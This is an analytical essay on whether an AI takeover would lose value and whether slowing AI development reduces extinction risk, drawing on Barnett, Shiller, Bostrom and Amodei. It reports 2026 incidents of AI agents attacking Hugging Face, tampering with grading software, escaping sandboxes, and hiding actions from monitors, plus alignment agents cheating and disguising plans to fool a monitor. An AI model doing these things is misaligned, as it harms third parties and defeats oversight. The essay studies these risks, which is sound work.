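Some people think an AI takeover would not produce a civilisation at all. They argue that an AI is powerful because it can steer the world towards a goal, and that it can do this extremely well without the joy, curiosity and friendship that humans happen to want. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book on superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks the most likely result of a takeover is a universe with little or no conscious experience, filled with something as pointless as microscopic paperclips.

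An AI takeover might then be worse than an asteroid that wiped out humanity. After the asteroid, intelligent life might evolve again on Earth, and one participant in these debates thinks it probably would within 300 million years. Greaves and MacAskill consider it extremely unlikely that humans would evolve again, but another species might build a civilisation, and so might beings on other planets. An AI that spread through the galaxy could use up the resources these civilisations would need.

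### What would it do with its resources?

In an essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noticed that many people compare AIs to children and feel that parents should be glad for their children, whatever the children choose to do. He thought it just as realistic to compare AIs to companies, and to imagine an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. Nobody can tell from either analogy whether a future run by AI would be good.

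Christiano also distinguished between an AI that can itself suffer or flourish and an AI whose goals we would be glad to see fulfilled. He thought the goals mattered more for the long-run future, because a powerful AI's goals determine what happens to everything it controls. An AI might enjoy every paperclip it made and still fill most of the galaxy with objects that feel nothing. In a later discussion, he said such an AI would probably not create much valuable experience by accident, because nobody would be trying to create it.

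Barnett doubts that real AIs would have such strange goals. Developers train them largely on human writing, so he expects them to acquire many human ideas about what is worth having, if not exactly our preferences. He adds that a human's desire for a luxury watch is no nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip, but that satisfying either could make a conscious being happy.

He also points out that humans are hardly trying to maximise wellbeing. Few people are total utilitarians. Most of the animals people breed are for food, and birth rates are falling around the world. Most people would rather keep a forest natural than replace it with a data centre full of happy AIs. An AI that cared less about nature might produce more wellbeing than people would.

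An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides need to establish. Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources. Each unit spent on ordinary consumption produces one unit of wellbeing, while each unit spent deliberately on creating happy minds produces a thousand. If humanity spends 1% of its resources on creating happy minds, its future is worth 99 × 1 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,099 units of wellbeing. The table shows what an AI's future would be worth.

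| Share the AI spends on creating happy minds | Value of its future | *w* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18% |
| 1% | 1,099 | 100% |
| 2% | 2,098 | 191% |

In this example, a small minority that tries to create wellbeing matters much more than everyone else's consumption. Barnett's point that most humans aren't utilitarians is therefore weaker than it looks. He would have to show either that AIs are at least as likely as humans to include a utilitarian minority, or that no such human minority will ever have resources to spend. One of his critics expects people to become more altruistic as they think more about their values, but Barnett expects ordinary economic demand to matter much more than morality.

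Even people who see considerable value in AI minds tend to put *w* well below 100%. One participant in an earlier discussion thought a misaligned AI that took over might achieve 10% to 30% of the future's potential value. If so, and if the future lasts a billion years, as Bostrom assumes, cutting the risk of such a takeover by one percentage point would be worth a delay of seven to nine million years, compared with ten million if *w* were zero.

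The share could also be negative. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and a superintelligence might give its worker systems something similar if that made them more efficient. Humans evolved empathy because they depended on each other, which might not be true of a superintelligence with no equals. If its future contained as much suffering as the good future would have contained happiness, *w* would be −100%, and preventing a takeover would be worth twice as much as preventing a harmless extinction.

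A reader who was broadly sympathetic to Barnett raised a related worry. He said AIs would probably spend much more time working than consuming, so their experiences at work would matter most. He thought an intelligent AI might not need pain to avoid harmful actions, but that fear and stress might still be useful to it.

Human control does not guarantee that AIs would be happy either. People already run factory farms, and they might treat digital workers no better. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and making them dangerous. A safety programme that aligned AIs by making them suffer could lower the value of the good future, and a utilitarian would have to count that against the programme.

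An AI that seized power might also be worse than an average AI, because one willing to kill eight billion people to get what it wants probably gives little weight to the wellbeing of others. Barnett's argument from training data is most persuasive for AIs that have absorbed much of human morality, but those AIs are also the least likely to kill everybody.

### Replacing humanity on purpose

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, goes further than Barnett and argues that humanity ought to arrange its own replacement. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds like ours in every morally relevant way, but without human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that can't be satisfied.

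Most people agree that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by badly damaging the climate, even if the people who suffered would never have been born otherwise. Shiller thinks it is hard to hold this view without also accepting that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this takes comparatively little sacrifice. Land, energy and materials are limited, and if they could support much better lives for artificial beings than for humans, the decent thing would be to have artificial descendants instead of human ones.

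He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would shrink gradually as people had fewer biological children, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether it would be wrong to refuse.

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection make life worthwhile. He answers that designers could include whatever imperfections are good for artificial beings, and that humans are unlikely to have just the right amount of misery by luck. The second is that medicine could improve humans instead. He thinks it would be easier to start afresh, and notes that human bodies would still need a great deal of food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could be much more varied, and that a few small human communities could survive if the species is worth preserving.

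If Shiller is right, preferring humans to any possible successor is hard to justify on utilitarian grounds. But his argument doesn't support building misaligned AI quickly, because it applies only once we can design beings whose lives are significantly better than ours, and that requires us to understand and control what we are making. Someone who hopes for such successors should want researchers to find out what makes an AI conscious and happy before anyone hands the planet over to it. Shiller also thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created a conscious mind.

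Christiano suggested another way to find a good successor. Suppose we could simulate evolution on Earth until it produced an intelligent civilisation slightly less advanced than our own. Nobody would have aligned these beings with human preferences, but we could watch how they behaved and hand them control only if they seemed decent. One test would be whether they would do the same for a civilisation they had simulated. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary on the essay, identifies the golden rule as his guide for dealing with AIs. One reader doubted that anyone could predict an alien society well enough to carry out the test, and thought this might be as hard as aligning an AI.

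Both proposals involve choosing a successor carefully. In a takeover, the successor is whichever AI happens to escape human control.

### Do preferences count without feelings?

Some utilitarians say that what matters is whether beings get what they want. This view strengthens Barnett's argument in one way, since he thinks an AI's preferences could count even if it had no experiences. He also points out that people who fear AI usually assume that AIs will pursue goals of their own, so they can't easily deny that AIs will have preferences of some kind.

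But it is unclear which goals matter morally. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is cold, but few people think opening a window wrongs it. Barnett expects future AIs to be much more like people than thermostats, because economic pressure will favour systems that can plan and act on their own. One critic accepted that AIs might act this way but thought it was still an open question whether this would give them morally important preferences.

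A theory that counts every satisfied preference also makes utopia implausibly easy to achieve. An AI could create a trillion minds whose only preference was that two and two make four, and all of them would be satisfied. Most people would see little value in that future. To avoid calling it a utopia, a preference utilitarian has to say that some preferences matter more than others, which again raises the question of whether an AI's preferences would be the kind that matter more.

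Another critic used preference utilitarianism to argue against Barnett. Existing people want humanity to continue, but unbuilt AIs have no preferences, so we frustrate none by never building them. The critic compared this to a couple who would rather have a baby than a robot. Neither would lose anything by never existing, so the couple may choose the one they want.

Barnett replied that people do want humanity to survive, but fairly weakly, since they spend most of their money on themselves and their families and save little for later generations. The critic answered that one person's savings can hardly affect whether humanity survives, so this behaviour is weak evidence of how much people care. He expected that, given a vote, people would reject a few more years of life in exchange for a much higher risk of extinction.

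That reply is convincing, but the couple's choice doesn't settle the larger question. If we know that either humans or AIs will inhabit the future, we should care which group would have more unfulfilled preferences. A third participant pointed out that a person-affecting view can account for this, because beings who will certainly suffer if they exist can have a complaint even though they don't exist yet. Total utilitarians have to compare the two groups anyway, because they think creating a satisfied being adds value.

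### Who has to prove their case?

Barnett says that we know too little about future AIs to assume they would produce less value than humans, and that they might produce more. He therefore recommends suspending judgment about the very long term and giving more weight to effects in the near future, which he thinks are easier to predict. A critic called it a strong claim that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as ours, and said Barnett can't shift the burden of proof by calling doubters speciesist.

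But delay can still be worthwhile even if we don't know *w*. If *w* is equally likely to be 0% or 100%, its expected value is 50%. Reducing the risk of takeover then gains half as much as Bostrom thought, and a reduction of one percentage point is worth five million years of delay. Barnett needs a substantial chance that the AI's future would be better than ours to cancel the gain completely. For example, if *w* is equally likely to be 0% or 200%, its expected value is 100% and preventing a takeover gains nothing.

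The case against delay can sometimes succeed even if *w* is below 100%. If other dangers pose a 0.1% risk per decade and AGI would end them, a ten-year delay that cuts the takeover risk by one percentage point is worthwhile only if *w* is below about 90%. But hardly anyone in the debate defends an estimate that high.

Barnett's critics also have reason to expect less value from misaligned AI, because many goals have nothing to do with wellbeing, and a goal picked at random would probably produce very little of it. Humans at least know happiness and suffering from experience, and some try to increase happiness and reduce suffering. Barnett answers that AI goals won't be random, because people will shape them through training. His answer narrows the gap between the value we should expect from humans and from AIs, but it gives no reason to expect more from AIs.

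The strongest reply to Barnett is that if people stay in control and later discover that certain AIs would make better use of the galaxy, they can still hand it over. They probably can't get it back if an AI takes control first. For this reason, Christiano preferred aligned AI even to an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor.

Suppose a future under human control is worth 1 unit, and a future run by AI is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. Handing over control now has an expected value of 1. If people first find out which kind of AI they have and hand over control only to the good kind, the expected value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

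Barnett objects that this gives human values a special status, and that delay is not neutral because the people who wait will die and a later generation will make the decision. That generation might cling to power even if it learned that AIs would do better. This is a good objection to the figure of 1.5, but even if there were only a 10% chance that people would hand over to a good AI, the expected value of waiting would be 0.5 × (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.05, which is still higher than 1. Keeping the option to hand over has some value unless people would never use it, or unless waiting does enough harm to cancel the gain.

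A voluntary handover would have its own dangers. In an essay, Forethought asks whether the best future is one in which AIs make the important moral decisions. It worries, among other things, that they might not reflect enough on ethics, and that a handover might lock in one set of values or help someone seize power. People can investigate these questions before handing over control, unless AIs take it first.

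### More minds sooner, or better lives?

The second part of Barnett's argument is a positive case for speed. Total utilitarians usually favour a larger population, even if each member has a less comfortable life. A trillion AIs with a wellbeing of 1 each would have ten times the total wellbeing of ten billion people with a wellbeing of 10 each. Human population growth has slowed, but AIs could multiply as fast as people could build computers. Barnett therefore compares hastening AI to speeding up population growth.

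The comparison depends on whether the AIs would have good lives. If their average wellbeing were −0.2, a trillion of them would have a total wellbeing of −200 billion, and creating them sooner would mean more suffering. Even if their lives were good, starting a year earlier would add only a billionth to a billion-year future.

Improving the lives of AIs could do much more good than hastening their arrival. If research made their lives 1% better throughout a billion-year future, that would be worth as much as having them arrive ten million years sooner. Even with only a one-in-a-million chance of success, the research would be worth as much as having them arrive ten years sooner. It might show how to tell whether a system is conscious, or how to train it without causing distress.

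Barnett argues that this kind of comparison applies a double standard too. He suggests that supporting AI population growth today might also have a lasting effect, by making a very large population more likely in the distant future. He calls both long-term effects very speculative.

But a 1% improvement in welfare only has to last a century, not a billion years, to match one year of acceleration. If there is a one-in-ten chance of achieving it, it has to last a thousand years. For the investor whose $50 million brings AGI forward by four minutes, a guaranteed 1% improvement would match her contribution in less than seven hours.

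An early improvement in AI welfare might also last, because an AI can copy itself exactly, including its goals and perhaps its capacity to suffer, and the first systems may help design their successors. Building AGI in 2031 instead of 2032 would probably not change the size of the AI population in the distant future, which will depend mostly on energy and computing power. A utilitarian who cares about AI minds as much as human ones would therefore do better to spend money on AI welfare than on speeding up an AGI company.

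### How many effective altruists are strict utilitarians?

When Barnett asked why so few effective altruists favour acceleration, one of them suggested that few are hardcore hedonistic utilitarians. Another agreed, adding that a person can reject Barnett's conclusion without departing far from that theory. A third wondered whether anyone had put the argument to committed hedonists.

Effective altruists who call themselves utilitarians could still disagree about whether a future run by AI would be worth less. The label covers people who care only about pleasure and pain, people who care about preferences, and people who find utilitarianism mostly right but add special duties. Barnett, who is in the last group, describes his ethics as combining attachment to particular living people with impartial concern for everyone else's wellbeing.

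Several of Barnett's critics openly gave reasons that were not utilitarian. One said that he values human civilisation above an AI civilisation that had killed everyone, and that he gives this preference considerable weight. He also said he does not fully trust utilitarianism in extreme cases, and prefers to argue that human extinction would be terrible by ordinary moral standards. His position fits Barnett's description, but he does not consider it a mistake.

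Others seem to reject the factual assumption that AIs would produce much wellbeing. Soares wrote in a post that a takeover would probably leave a universe with little conscious experience, and that was also the most common answer in the polls attached to it. Barnett concluded from a Twitter poll that the image of a paperclip-making AI strongly influences how effective altruists think about the subject. Polls of whoever reads a post are weak evidence about a movement, but these suggest that many people have a utilitarian reason for fearing misaligned AI, even if they haven't defended it in detail. If so, Barnett is wrong to attribute their case for delay to a preference for the human species.

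People who accept much of his argument don't necessarily want to hasten AGI either. One effective altruist wrote that he had been moving from AI safety to animal welfare, partly because misaligned AI did not seem clearly bad to him. He thought an advanced AI should ideally aim at the greatest total happiness. Another commentator doubted that such a shift was a reason to accelerate AI, because teaching a superintelligence to care impartially about all beings is probably harder than teaching it to serve humans and would take even longer.

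## Does slowing AI down make it safer?

Arguments for delaying AGI assume that people would use the extra time to make it safer. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would hardly lower the risk. He would still accept a one-year delay if it cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die of disease and old age in the meantime.

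He would accept a delay that cuts the risk by ten percentage points a year and reject one that cuts it by a tenth of a point. For someone who counts only people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts extinction risk by more than about 0.8 points. About 0.8% of people die each year, so such a delay would save more lives than it lost even if AGI could prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived. If future generations count too, a much smaller reduction is usually enough.

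Removing 0.8 percentage points of risk is harder when the risk is small. A year of safety work would have to remove about a twenty-fifth of a 20% risk, but two-fifths of a 2% risk. Barnett says he would accept a delay that removed ten percentage points, but his estimate of the risk is too low for any delay to remove that much.

### What people could do with more time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads a leading AGI company, asks companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without halting training. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if companies spent it on alignment.

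Two developments persuaded Amodei. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing much faster because it increasingly helps build its own successors. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unprompted, and tried to break into the software that graded their work. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

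He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. The models were then too weak to deceive, cheat or hack seriously, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. Bostrom's timing models are based on a similar idea, that safety research goes fastest once researchers can study the real system. If both are right, a year of delay is worth more now than in 2023, and may be worth even more just before AGI.

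Whether slowing AI down makes it safer depends on how much safety work people finish before each new step in capability. If a company has 200 people working on safety and its next model is six months away, they will do 100 person-years of work before it arrives. A six-week delay would add 23 person-years, while moving another 100 people to safety would add 50 without any delay. More staff can't fully replace time, since some experiments take months however many people work on them. But companies that wanted more safety research could have had much of it without slowing down. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". A delay would do little to correct that unless companies also moved people and computing power to safety work.

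Extra time could also help lawmakers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that political institutions move much more slowly than AI. In four years, he says, AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and few legislatures can pass a law on a new subject and set up a competent regulator in that time. He wants the law to require risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators working inside each company, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei's proposal would also let regulators block the training or release of a model if they judged the risk unacceptable.

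But governments may waste the time a slowdown gives them. Bostrom warns that a push for a pause could produce "safety theater", rules that add paperwork and slow useful products without addressing the real dangers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a blogger who favors making risk reports compulsory doubts that anyone could write the requirement so that a determined company couldn't game it.

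The third hope is that a joint slowdown would ease the pressure to race. A company that stops to run more tests loses ground to its rivals, but if they all slow down together, none has to skip tests to keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed with Amodei, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Promises to slow down are hard to check, which is why Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The blogger complains that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both also want to protect trade secrets.

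Amodei admits that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support, and the first reactions from Washington and Beijing were hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House has since backed industry-wide steps like his outside evaluators and moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither step by itself limits the pace of AI.

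### Do people learn safety by using AI?

Barnett's main objection to delay is that aeroplanes, cars, lifts, electrical systems and anaesthesia became safer because people used them on a large scale, found out what went wrong and fixed it in the next version. Laboratory experiments and long periods of abstract thought achieved much less. He thinks AI works the same way, so a pause would interrupt the process that makes it safe. As evidence, he points out that chatbots have become better at doing what users want and at following their safety guidelines. He considers it logically possible that this good behaviour is an act, but sees no evidence that it is.

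Widespread use reveals faults that no laboratory would find, but people can learn from an accident only if someone is left to investigate it. After an air crash, investigators can look for the cause, and authorities can ground other aircraft of the same type until engineers fix it. After human extinction, nobody could do this. So although the history of anaesthesia is a good guide to ordinary AI faults, such as bad medical advice, it is a poor guide to a failure that nobody would survive.

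A slower pace also gives people longer to learn from each model. One effective altruist made this point to Barnett, agreeing that society adapts to a technology as it spreads but adding that this is harder when the technology changes very fast. If companies waited an extra year before training new models, people would keep using the current ones and engineers would keep fixing them. So Barnett's argument is good against locking finished models away, but much weaker against leaving more time between models.

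The attack on Hugging Face casts doubt on Barnett's claim about good behaviour. It was not an isolated case. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Barnett based his claim on how models treat their users, who would not have seen any of this. The incidents don't prove that AI systems have secret long-term plans, but they show that a model can be polite in conversation and still break into other people's computers when it works on its own. But they also support Barnett in one way, because OpenAI discovered these faults by running the agents.

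Barnett also asks for a historical case in which general caution before a great change turned out to be right. He doubts that Britain would have done better to industrialise slowly, and points out that restraining a whole society usually takes coercion. That is a reason to demand good evidence that a particular delay will help. But the Industrial Revolution is a weak precedent for a technology that might kill everyone, because industrial machinery posed no such risk.

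### How a delay could backfire

If only careful developers slow down, less careful ones may catch up. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A single company could therefore pause for a few months before losing its lead, and the United States for perhaps a year. Amodei's "year or two" is longer than either, so his plan depends on China agreeing to slow down or doing so for other reasons. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports to bring this about, including limits on the sale of advanced chips to China and better protection against the theft of models.

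Rivals might gain less than these figures suggest. Some progress by copying the leader, for example by training their models on a better model's answers, so they have less to copy when the leader slows down. Catching up is also easier than pulling ahead. For this reason, the blogger who criticised Amodei's second essay thinks America's lead over China is larger than Amodei allows. If so, a pause by the leaders would slow everyone to some degree, though less than an agreement would.

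Another danger is that unused computing power builds up. If companies stop training large models while chips and algorithms keep improving, they can use several years of improvements at once when the pause ends. Bostrom fears that AI would then improve suddenly, giving people no chance to get used to the systems in between.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AGI is four models away and companies finish one a year. They pause for two years after the second model, then use improved chips to finish the last two in a single year. AGI arrives in year five instead of year four, so the two-year pause delays it by only one year. Researchers also have six months with the last model before AGI instead of a year. If Amodei is right that they learn most from the most advanced systems, the pause might leave them less well prepared than steady progress would have. Governments could avoid most of this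 problem by lifting the limits gradually, or by restricting chips as well. Slowing down throughout, as Amodei suggests, also builds up less unused computing power than a complete stop.

A pause can also go wrong through politics. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including these:

- Countries sign a treaty and then cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict.
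- The economy slows, and people fight harder over what there is.
- People stay exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, which better AI might have reduced.
- The campaign for a pause makes some of its supporters violent and its opponents more stubborn.

The list shows that a pause could do harm, but not that it probably would. Bostrom also mentions that a failed campaign might have good effects, such as more money for safety research. Without a pause, companies that race each other also cut corners and provoke rival governments, and a fair comparison would have to include those failures. The list is most useful as advice on designing a pause, which should start late, have a plan for the time and a set end date, and let outsiders check that everyone has stopped.

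### Speeding up protection instead

Differential technological development means speeding up technologies that protect people relative to those that endanger them, rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology. A government might pay for better vaccines, safer software and ways to detect deception by AI, while limiting the training of more powerful general models. The order in which inventions arrive can matter a great deal even if all of them eventually arrive. For example, people are much safer if they learn to make a vaccine for a new virus within days before anyone can use AI to design such a virus.

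One effective altruist suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down large language models. Barnett replied that AlphaFold will do far less for human health than general AI agents that can take over many kinds of work, because medical progress depends on the whole economy. For example, no amount of medical research in 1925 could have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the machines also needed industries that didn't exist yet, such as large plants for making liquid helium. He concluded that general agents are both useful and dangerous because they can advance almost any technology, so nobody can remove the danger without also removing much of the benefit.

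Barnett is probably right that society can't get most of the benefits of AGI from narrow tools, but people can still decide what a general model does first. For example, an AI that is good at breaking into computers can find holes in a hospital's network before criminals do. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* describes a small experiment of this kind. When Anthropic trains a model that advances its capabilities, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop more powerful ones, so that researchers have time to examine it.

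However, safety and capability are sometimes hard to separate. A method that makes an agent more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and the profits pay for the next model. Defence also takes longer than attack in some fields. An AI might find a flaw in widely used software in minutes, while thousands of organisations take months to install the fix. In those fields, putting protection first also requires some delay.

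### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pauses

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI tightened its security, cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them.

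OpenAI says it repaired the flaws and found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors noticing. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on, so the repair helped people outside the company too. The Straits Times adds that METR and another group of safety researchers, Redwood Research, had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

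So 11 days were enough to find and repair serious faults, which answers the worry that companies would have nothing to do during a pause. But OpenAI mainly improved the barriers around its models. Nobody has shown that the models became less likely to try to break through them, and a more capable model might find a way out that these agents missed. OpenAI might have made the same repairs without stopping training. The pause probably made the repairs more urgent, but we can't tell from one company's experience how much difference that made.

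Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November 2026. It postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by then. He called it a precaution and said no incident had prompted it, although Anthropic's models had been involved in incidents similar to the one at Hugging Face but less severe. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues. It also set up closely guarded computers for its most sensitive models, postponed the release of some advanced ones and began to check whether new algorithms would make its models harder to monitor.

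Much of this work protects Anthropic's models from theft. That matters for safety, because whoever ends up with a stolen model could remove its safeguards, but it does little to stop a model from pursuing its own goals. The number of repairs is also a poor measure of progress, because it depends on how many faults there were at the start and how many remain.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was disappointed by how small the slowdown was. After Amodei's first essay, he compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and complained that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 when the only safe course was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50, and he finds the 14-day waiting period grossly inadequate.

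He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would then add up to 84 days, far less than the year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. But Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days at first, which would add up to between 12 and 18 months and roughly match his own argument. Even these longer waits would cause less delay than their total length, because the company could continue its research with older models.

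In his second essay, Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks developers can make the risk very small if they make the right choices. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His critics point out that he doesn't explain why he is so confident. He knows far more than most people about what happens inside an AI company, but his own company would profit from continuing and was among the leaders when he asked everyone to slow down. His essays are good evidence that some insiders believe more time would help, but he doesn't measure how much it would help.

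### Can AI do the safety research?

If AI could do safety research, a short delay might achieve as much as a long one does now. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether it can in an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small AI models, including deception, flattery and falling for users' attempts to trick them into giving harmful help. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about half an hour and checked the score, then tried again, for up to two days.

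To make the scores meaningful, the researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. They also forbade the agents to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and kept one test for each fault hidden.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, outperformed the untrained model on the hidden tests, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents took about six hours on average to beat the best human idea. They cost roughly $4 an hour, not counting the hardware for training, while the researchers were paid $150.

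The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because they could test about 150 methods and keep the best, while the human researchers had to submit an idea without trying it. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet's corrections closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This result matters most for the question of delay, because the plan is for each generation of AI to help align a stronger one.

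The version of the study on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized alignment failures" is more accurate, because the agents can only improve what somebody has learned to measure. A new or very rare fault has no test, and such a fault may be the one that matters in a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. They also warn that some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make experiments much slower. Alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research, where results are easier to get.

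The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to get a luckier score, but some disguised forbidden plans so that the AI monitor would approve them. The monitors found no cheating behind the methods in the final results. Chen and colleagues say that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that later ones might.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research could make people too confident. An agent that learns to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes those reviewers don't notice. Its mistakes may also differ from human ones, and many copies of the same AI are likely to share a blind spot. If three studies each have a 10% chance of overlooking a danger, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.1% if they are independent, but 10% if the same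 AI did all three and has the same blind spot each time. People who supervised automated research outside Anthropic found the results hard to judge, because each run produced a couple of hundred sets of proposed code changes, written in dense jargon, and readers often came away with the wrong impression.

For known faults, automation makes a delay more productive because it can test hundreds of methods in a few weeks. It may also make a long delay unnecessary, since companies could do this work while they build the next model. For faults that nobody can measure yet, people still have to think of the right question and judge the answer, and a delay gives them time for that.

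### How much risk does a year of delay remove?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's actions in 2026 don't show how many percentage points of extinction risk a year of delay would remove. Amodei expects a large reduction and Barnett expects almost none, while Bostrom assumes a rate in his timing models. The table shows the effects of a two-year slowdown if it halved the risk or cut it by a tenth. Using the figures above, delay is good for people alive today if each year of it lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

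| Risk without a slowdown | Points removed per year if two years halve the risk | Points removed per year if two years cut it by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Barnett's two thresholds are near opposite corners of the table. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% and that a two-year delay would halve it expects a larger reduction than the ten points a year he asked for. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and that the delay would remove a tenth of it expects exactly the trade he rejects. In the rows from 5% to 10%, the decision depends on how much safety research reduces the risk, which the two sides dispute. If a slowdown let reckless developers take the lead, every number in the table could be negative.

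Researchers can't measure the rate directly, because extinction can happen only once. But outside evaluators could run the same tests on a company's models before and after a pause, and compare the results with those of a company that kept going. They could count how often agents try to leave their closed environments, how often they hide what they are doing and how often monitors catch them. This would show whether pauses reduce known kinds of misbehaviour, but not whether they reduce the risk of an unforeseen catastrophe.

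Short delays need much less evidence to justify them than long ones. If AGI arrived 11 days later, about 1.9 million people would die during the delay, so it would have to reduce extinction risk by only about 0.02 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. A six-week delay would have to reduce it by about 0.09 points. Because other companies kept working during the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, AGI may arrive at nearly the same time anyway, so the pauses probably led to fewer deaths than these figures imply, but each made only one company's models safer. A slowdown of a year or two across the whole industry could do much more good, but it would have to reduce extinction risk by between 0.8 and 1.6 points, and nobody yet has evidence that it would.
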